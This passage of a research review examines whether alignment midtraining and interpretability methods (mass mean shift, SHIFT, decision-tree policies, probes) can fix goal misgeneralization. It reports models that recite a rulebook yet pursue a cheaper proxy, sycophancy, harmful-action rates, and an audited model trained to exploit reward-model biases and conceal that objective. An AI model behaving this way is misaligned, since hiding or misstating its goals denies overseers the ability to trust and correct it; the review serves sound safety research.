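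| Yes | Favour the charter | 92 | 91 | 88 |
| Yes | Favour the cheapest crew | 13 | 5 | 9 |

Without any charter documents, 164 correct examples did about as well as midtraining on tens or hundreds of millions of tokens: better for one model, worse for another and equally well for the third. (For GLM-4.5-Air, 11% of the answers in the third row were unreadable, which lowers its score.) Combining the examples with midtraining worked best for all three models. A developer who can easily move the coin should therefore do so, with or without midtraining. Documents would be more valuable for goals that developers can describe but can't demonstrate in every relevant situation.

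### Rules the model only read about

To test that use, Baines and colleagues looked at rules missing from the example assignments. The charter has seven rules that can decide between crews, and the documents covered all seven. This time, the crew chosen in every example was the charter's choice rather than the cheapest, but only five of the rules ever determined the answer.

Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without the documents. For the other two rules, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of choosing the right crew from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. So the documents gave the models some information that the examples lacked, but the models did not apply it reliably.

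About half of the documents contained worked examples, in which a fictional dispatcher applied a rule to particular crews. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two missing rules with general descriptions, the improvement shrank further. In a related test, they removed the worked examples of every rule and then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on ambiguous assignments. The model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% for the version whose documents included worked examples and 22% for the control. This result weakens the hope that a model can learn a principle from a description and apply it to new cases. It doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding about reasons, because Anthropic's stories and transcripts showed an AI reasoning through particular situations.

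The researchers found much the same with an invented version of the programming language Python. Four of its rules appeared in the fine-tuning examples, and four others appeared only in the documents. Fine-tuning made the models use the second set of rules less often. In a separate model trained with reinforcement learning, use of those rules rose over time but levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%.

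Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the charter documents. The researchers tested this on Gemma 4 26B, which can reason before it answers. With supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the midtrained version followed the charter 40% of the time and the control 20%, according to the paper's full results, though its main text gives a larger gain of 34 points. When they instead used reinforcement learning and had the model answer immediately, the difference shrank to 8 points, and both versions mostly chose the cheapest crew.

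When the model could reason first, midtraining gave it a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly after 256 steps of reinforcement learning. The midtrained model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Both goals led to the same answer in every training case, so the reward did not favour either one, and the preference for the cheapest crew must come from the biases of the model and the training method.

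Questioning a model about its goal would not have exposed the problem. After the test with 164 conflicting examples, one GLM model still followed the charter and the other had mostly stopped. The two knew the rules about equally well and were about equally likely to say that following rules matters more than profit.

These experiments support only tentative conclusions. They cover only a few model families, and most results come from a single training run. The dispatch task is simple and artificial. The researchers also expect that leading AI companies have better midtraining methods than the public ones used in the experiments. The documents had no effect on the smallest model tested, which has 4 billion parameters.

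Midtraining worked better in their version of Li and colleagues' test of harmful actions. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples showed bad behaviour, Qwen2.5-32B's harmful-action rate rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, compared with 65% without it. When the share reached 20%, the midtrained model was as harmful as the original model before this training, but still less harmful than the version without midtraining. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and didn't return to its original rate until the share reached 80%.

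### Does it carry over to realistic tasks?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is the main attempt by another leading AI company to test the method. The researchers midtrained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had written about well-behaved AI. They midtrained a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three on reasoning problems, such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

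On the original study's multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than before. The differences largely disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, including tests for deception and blackmail, the two midtrained copies scored about the same as each other on most measures, and at least as well as the third. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

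Surprisingly, documents about badly behaved AI improved the model's behaviour in conversation. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have worked by making the model more likely to draw on ideas about AI alignment, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after assistant training, their model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose fewer harmful actions than the one trained on ordinary text. However, in a small synthetic experiment, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that pretraining on more examples of unwanted behaviour made that behaviour spread further after fine-tuning on a difficult task.

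The dispatch experiment suggests that OpenAI's explanation isn't true of midtraining in general, since documents about the charter and documents about profit pushed the model in opposite directions. If it were, documents would be a poor way to specify a goal, because a model would respond to their subject and not to what they recommend. Stories about good and bad AI may simply be a weak way to describe a goal.

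OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary and remains interested in other kinds of midtraining. It tried only one type of document, and it may have used too few. It also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, although safety training might have strengthened that effect.

Even training on unrelated material can weaken the effects of midtraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 documents that associated AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. But the advantage disappeared after both models had trained on 5,000 unrelated instructions. The comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant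 tokens as the answers. The researchers belong to a group that promotes compassion in AI, although the loss of the advantage doesn't favour their cause.

These results conflict less when we take into account what each model learned after reading the documents.

| Study | Training after the documents | What remained of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour | The improvement lasted |
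| Tice and colleagues | Assistant training that included safety examples | A large improvement on multiple-choice questions |
| OpenAI | Reasoning training without safety examples | Small differences on multiple-choice questions, and none on average in agent tasks |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5,000 unrelated instructions | None |
| Baines and colleagues | Supervised examples that fit both goals | A large effect |
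| Baines and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on cases that fit both goals | A small difference |
| Baines and colleagues | Examples of which 2% favoured the other goal | Little |

The effect generally lasted when later training pushed in the same direction as the documents, and was much less reliable when later training was neutral or pushed the other way. The studies used different models, documents and tests, so later training may not fully explain the difference. Brown and Young's maze agents kept their early goals through a second stage of training, but they had been rewarded for pursuing those goals, whereas a midtrained model has only been trained on documents about its goals.

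When a goal is underdetermined, meaning that later training doesn't favor it over the proxy, the evidence that pretraining can make the model learn it is mixed. There is a strong result from supervised examples, but the results from reinforcement learning, which developers usually use to train agents, are weak. Relying on documents alone would be risky, especially since the model may still describe the intended goal correctly after it has stopped pursuing it.

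## Can interpretability find and correct a wrong goal?

Interpretability can correct a wrong rule even when the training data fit the right and wrong rules equally well. In the clearest example, researchers inspected the features a small text classifier relied on and removed those irrelevant to its task, which made it about as good as a classifier trained on better data. But deleting some words from the training text worked about as well in that case, and it's much less clear that interpretability methods can fix an agent's goal.

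### Why looking inside could help

Neither questioning a model nor watching it in training can reliably reveal its goal. But two agents that make the same moves may choose them in different ways. One might track the position of the coin and the other the position of the wall, and a person who could see this difference would know which agent to keep. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, so they suggest interpretability as a way around it.

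For this to work, the network has to represent the two goals differently. The CoinRun agent may not, since Trinh and colleagues suspect it doesn't represent the coin at all. A researcher might still discover that such an agent heads for the wall, but wouldn't find a coin-seeking part to strengthen.

A person also has to recognize the intended goal. Someone who looks at two features and picks the one that matters adds a fact that the training data lacked, as did the person who chose between the CoinRun agent's two candidate rewards. A method that uses a network's internals automatically, without human judgement or new data, can only change which of the possible solutions training favours, so we should expect it to have much the same limits as a robustness algorithm.

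### A policy small enough to read

A decision tree is a series of simple tests, each usually comparing one quantity with a threshold. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives the example of a tree that decides whether a bank should grant credit. It checks whether the customer already has a loan, then whether their balance is at least 10,354.5, and then whether they are older than 26.5. Anyone who reads the tree can see which facts affect the decision.

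*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree like this as an agent's policy. In a case study on goal misgeneralization, the researchers trained an agent to reach a goal and avoid lava in a small grid world. They could see immediately from the finished tree that the agent had not learned the actual task. They then built test levels with the goal and the lava in random places, and retrained the agent on similar levels.

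So the researchers used interpretability to find the problem and new data to address it. This combination could be very useful, because developers can only move the coin if they know that its position matters. They could learn this from a tree that never refers to the coin, before the agent had failed any tests.

Few networks are this easy to read. SYMPOL's trees have about 50 nodes on average. Developers who already have a neural network can fit a tree that imitates it, but Marton shows that this often loses important information, so the tree may behave differently from the network. Developers might then approve a sensible-looking tree while the network pursues a wrong goal. One well-known method limits the loss by using trees with 1,000 nodes, which are too large for a person to follow easily.

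The tests in a tree also need to be about meaningful quantities. An input might be the contents of a particular square in a grid world, but in a photograph it's the brightness of a pixel, and a reader learns very little from a list of thresholds on pixels.

### An early test on reward models

For larger networks, researchers look for patterns in the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) compared several such methods with standard fine-tuning, using reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems. Each reward model was a version of the language model LLaMA-30B that had to judge which of two responses followed an instruction better.

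The researchers made 69 pairs of datasets, then trained models on the first of each pair and tested them on the second. Many pairs tested whether a model had learned something other than "prefer the response that follows the instruction". In one, the better response was always shorter in training and always longer in testing. In another, the test instructions offered a reward, such as $100, for disobeying.

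Standard fine-tuning often generalized well to very different subjects but did badly on tests like these. Across all the tests, the fine-tuned model was right 66% of the time. It agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks whichever response is more predictable as text, whether or not it follows the instruction, so this rule described the model slightly better than instruction-following did.

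The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 of these pairs. The best method on it was mass mean shift, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on the training responses and record the activations of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words.
2. Keep the 48 heads whose activations best separate good responses from bad ones in training.
3. For each of these heads, average the activations for the good responses, average those for the bad ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction that should point from "bad" to "good".
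4. Given two new responses, subtract the activations for one from those for the other, and check whether the difference points the same way.

In symbols, if *a<sub>h</sub>(R)* is the activation of head *h* for response *R*, the method computes

$$d_h = \bar{a}_h^{\,\text{good}} - \bar{a}_h^{\,\text{bad}} \qquad\quad \text{preference} = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{h} \cos\big(d_h,\; a_h(R_1) - a_h(R_2)\big)$$

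and picks *R<sub>1</sub>* if the preference is positive.

Suppose a head produces two numbers, one for how well a response follows the instruction and one for how short it is. If good responses average (3, 1) and bad ones (1, 1), the direction is the difference between them, (2, 0), which ignores length. But if the good responses in training are also shorter, the averages might be (3, 3) and (1, 1), which makes the direction (2, 2). If the better response in a new pair then scores 1 higher on following the instruction but 2 lower on shortness, the difference is (1, −2). Its dot product with (2, 2) is negative, so the method picks the worse response. The method uses concepts the model already has, but it doesn't identify which concept the developers care about.

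### Where the improvement came from

Clymer and colleagues scored each method by how much it improved on the crude rule:

$$\text{score} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

*S* is the method's test accuracy, *Z* is the accuracy of the crude rule, and *T* is the accuracy of a model trained on examples like those in the test. If the method gets 62% right, the crude rule 50%, and the specially trained model 96%, the method scores 12.5%.

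Over the 15 tests, mass mean shift averaged 12% and standard fine-tuning 4%. A method that matched the specially trained models would have scored 48%. Two other methods based on internal representations scored 9%. Even mass mean shift did about as well as guessing or worse on 6 of the 15 tests. It did far worse than guessing on questions whose instructions asked for a wrong answer.

The paper also gives a score for each test, and these show that the lead over standard fine-tuning came almost entirely from two of them. (The averages of these scores are slightly higher than the headline figures.)

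| Test | Mass mean shift | Standard fine-tuning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response changes from shorter to longer | 63% | 0% | 52% |
| Sycophancy | 23% | −10% | 0% |
| Average of the other 13 tests | 10% | 10% | −2% |

On the length test, the fine-tuned model must have picked the shorter response almost every time. The scores imply that mass mean shift was right about 60% of the time. It had mostly stopped relying on length but was still poor at recognizing the better response.

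This comparison was stricter than most because all the methods used the same model and training data, but it still favoured the newer methods in some ways. The researchers chose the 15 tests partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them, so almost any alternative would look better there than on a neutral selection. The two methods tied at 7% on tests of generalization to very different tasks, while mass mean shift led 14% to 9% on tests for particular mistakes. The researchers also copied the learning rate for fine-tuning LLaMA-30B from an earlier paper. Better tuning might shrink the gap, as it did for the robustness algorithms.

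New data often had a larger effect. On most of the pairs the researchers tried, replacing about six of the 650 training examples with examples like those in the test completely changed how the fine-tuned model generalized. But in the length test, the model kept relying on length even when the longer response was the better one in 10% of the training examples. Methods that use internal representations may be most valuable in cases like this, where a few distinguishing examples aren't enough.

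### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Mass mean shift leaves out the human judgement that could settle an underdetermined goal. SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), adds this judgement by having a person inspect the features behind a classifier's answers and remove the irrelevant ones.

They tested it on the task of telling professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get every answer right on that data by detecting either profession or gender. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

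A person can rarely make sense of a single neuron, because it tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few more meaningful features:

$$x = b + f_1(x)\,v_1 + f_2(x)\,v_2 + \cdots + \epsilon(x)$$

Each *v<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the *f<sub>i</sub>* are zero for any given text. The term *b* is the same for every text, and *ε(x)* is what the autoencoder does not capture, which was between 1% and 15% of the variance.

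To find the features that mattered, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's loss would rise if they set each feature to zero. For example, if the classifier gives the correct profession a probability of 90%, and this falls to 60% without a certain feature, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. That feature has an effect of 0.40. (They estimated these effects from gradients, which is much faster than removing thousands of features one at a time.)

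This left 67 features. The researchers read passages that strongly activated each one and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They set these 55 features to zero. In some cases, they then also retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies. They later repeated the experiment with a larger language model, Gemma-2-2B.

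The table gives accuracy in percent. The worst group is the one of the four that the classifier got wrong most often. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers match gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Profession (Pythia) | Gender (Pythia) | Worst group (Pythia) | Worst group (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Same number of random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
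| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The concept bottleneck, an existing method, trains a classifier only on how closely each text matches a list of concepts. SHIFT with retraining beat it on both models and nearly matched training on balanced data.

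This is the strongest result so far against the pessimistic argument. The training set contained no male nurses or female professors, so a robustness algorithm would have had no examples to separate gender from profession. SHIFT succeeded because people knew that gender shouldn't matter and could find the features that represented it. The random removals show that deleting features doesn't help by itself.

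### Would deleting the words have been enough?

The experiment has a weakness similar to the weak baselines in earlier robustness research. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too easy to show that SHIFT or sparse autoencoders are useful. Ten of the 55 removed features come from the start of the network, where it has looked up each word but not yet combined information across words. Removing only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55.

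The post then reports an even simpler approach, deleting pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr" from the biographies before training. A classifier trained on activations from the first layer of Pythia-70M scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% on its worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With activations from the fourth layer, which Marks and colleagues had used, it scored only 86.5%. SHIFT scored more than six points higher on that layer, but a developer who happened to try the first layer could have done without SHIFT. Without balanced data to test on, the developer might not have known which layer was better.

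Deleting "she" from the text uses much the same information as deleting a feature that detects "she". SHIFT's supposed advantage is that people can discover the spurious feature by inspecting the classifier, without knowing it in advance. This experiment doesn't test that very well, because the researchers had built the training set themselves and already knew that gender was the problem when they read through the features.

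Word deletion also wouldn't work for many wrong goals. The post gives the example of a model that does what looks good to humans instead of what they want, and no list of words separates those two goals. SHIFT would be most valuable for problems like this, but according to the post, no known research had tried to separate concepts so relevant to safety. The post mentions later work that found promising results on more complex datasets, but describes those settings as fairly artificial too.

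### Can a program choose the features?

Having a person read every feature would be slow in a large model. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns SHIFT into an automatic benchmark. The benchmark selects the 50 features most closely connected with the spurious concept and uses a language model to check whether they are interpretable. Most passed. Scores with and without this check had a correlation of 0.81, so the check made only a moderate difference to how the autoencoders compared.

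However, the benchmark picks its 50 features using knowledge of which concept is spurious. It measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates a known concept from the rest of the network. This is useful for comparing autoencoders, but it doesn't show that a program could discover an unknown concept.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that autoencoders trained to capture rare concepts raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy on the biographies from 76.0% to 88.5%. The researchers used the balanced data, rather than human judgement, to find the features most responsible for the classifier's reliance on gender, and tried removing between 1 and 200 of them. A developer with only the biased biographies couldn't do this. Using the test domain to choose a model in DomainBed has the same problem.

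The result does suggest that ordinary autoencoders miss some important features. The paper reports that the specialized ones explained part of what was previously left in the error term. A proxy goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations might be represented by rare features, so a person inspecting an ordinary autoencoder could find nothing suspicious even though the model still had the goal.

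### Removing a concept to steer training

Removing a feature can also change what a model learns next, which is probably why retraining helped SHIFT so much. Suppose a classifier adds up two signals, profession with a strength of 1 and gender with a strength of 2. They always agree in training, and the classifier has to output 1 for a nurse. If training starts with both weights at zero, it settles on the following weights:

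| Stage | Weight on profession | Weight on gender | Output for a female nurse | Output for a male nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |
| Gender removed | 0.2 | (none) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Retrained without gender | 1.0 | (none) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first, the classifier classifies the male nurse as a professor. Once gender is removed, it gets both nurses right, but its output is weak, so a little noise could reverse the answer. During retraining, profession is the only signal left that can reduce the loss, and its weight grows to 1.

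The same thing may have happened with Gemma-2-2B. Removing the features eliminated most of the bias but left worst-group accuracy at 50.0%. Retraining on the biased biographies raised it to 92.9%. Those biographies still fit both rules, but retraining on them helped because the classifier could no longer use the wrong one.

A developer could try this on an agent by suppressing the proxy while training continues. Training would then favor learning the intended goal even in levels where the two goals agree, so nobody would have to build levels that distinguish them. But an agent may need the proxy concept for other purposes. Without any representation of walls, the CoinRun agent would probably have trouble getting past obstacles. Marks and colleagues ran into this overlap when they removed individual neurons instead of autoencoder features. Even when they used balanced data to choose the neurons,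 worst-group accuracy on Pythia reached only 41.5%, because the neurons that carried gender were also useful for recognizing professions.

The agent might also relearn the concept. In the biography experiment, retraining changed only the final classifier, while the language model stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the whole network, so further training could produce a new representation of the wall if that led to reward.

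There is a little evidence that editing activations can guide a language model's fine-tuning. The best sycophancy fix in Chen and colleagues' comparison relied partly on such an edit, but the search that produced this fix also had more freedom in other ways.

### Does the feature control what the model does?

Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not be using it. For instance, Baines and colleagues' two GLM dispatchers had both learned the charter, but only one still followed it. A probe for the charter's rules would probably succeed on both, and could give developers false confidence in the dispatcher that no longer followed them.

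One way to check is to remove what the probe detects and see whether the behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a test that removes different groups of autoencoder features, including those the probe relies on, those the model's output is most sensitive to, and a random group of the same size. If removing the probe's features has no more effect than removing random ones, the probe has found information that is present in the model but doesn't affect its behaviour.

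The random group needs to be a fair match, because removing features that are often active disturbs a model more than removing ones that are almost always zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which studies how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, compares the features it identifies with random groups that are active about as often and as strongly. In one case, removing nine chosen features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random groups left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the chosen features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder design.

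That is good evidence that researchers can find features that control a particular behaviour. But they knew which behaviour they were looking for and could measure it directly. A wrong goal may not show in the model's behaviour until the model meets a situation nobody has tested.

### Looking for a goal that nobody has named

A fairer test would ask investigators to find a wrong goal without telling them what it was. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had four teams investigate a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit systematic biases in the reward models used for training on human feedback, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), so that others can test their own auditing methods.

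This setup avoids the main weakness of the biography experiment, since the people looking for the problem don't start with the answer. It's also harder than most cases of goal misgeneralization, because the model conceals its objective. But it may be easier in another way, because the researchers deliberately trained the objective into the model, which might make it more distinct than a goal that a network picks up by accident from ambiguous rewards. Exploiting a biased reward model is also closer to exploiting a wrongly specified reward than to the CoinRun agent's mistake.

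None of these experiments is as strict as the DomainBed comparison. GENIES comes closest, and it found only a small average advantage for methods that use internal representations. The biography experiment had a much more impressive result, but a simple baseline that the researchers hadn't tried turned out to do about as well.

A comparable test for agents could start with many copies of an agent trained on ambiguous levels, where some copies had learned the proxy goal and others the intended one. One team could inspect the networks, while another, with the same time and computing power, could only watch the agents play and design new levels. If the first team was no better at identifying the agents with the wrong goal, developers would do better to put their effort into finding new levels.
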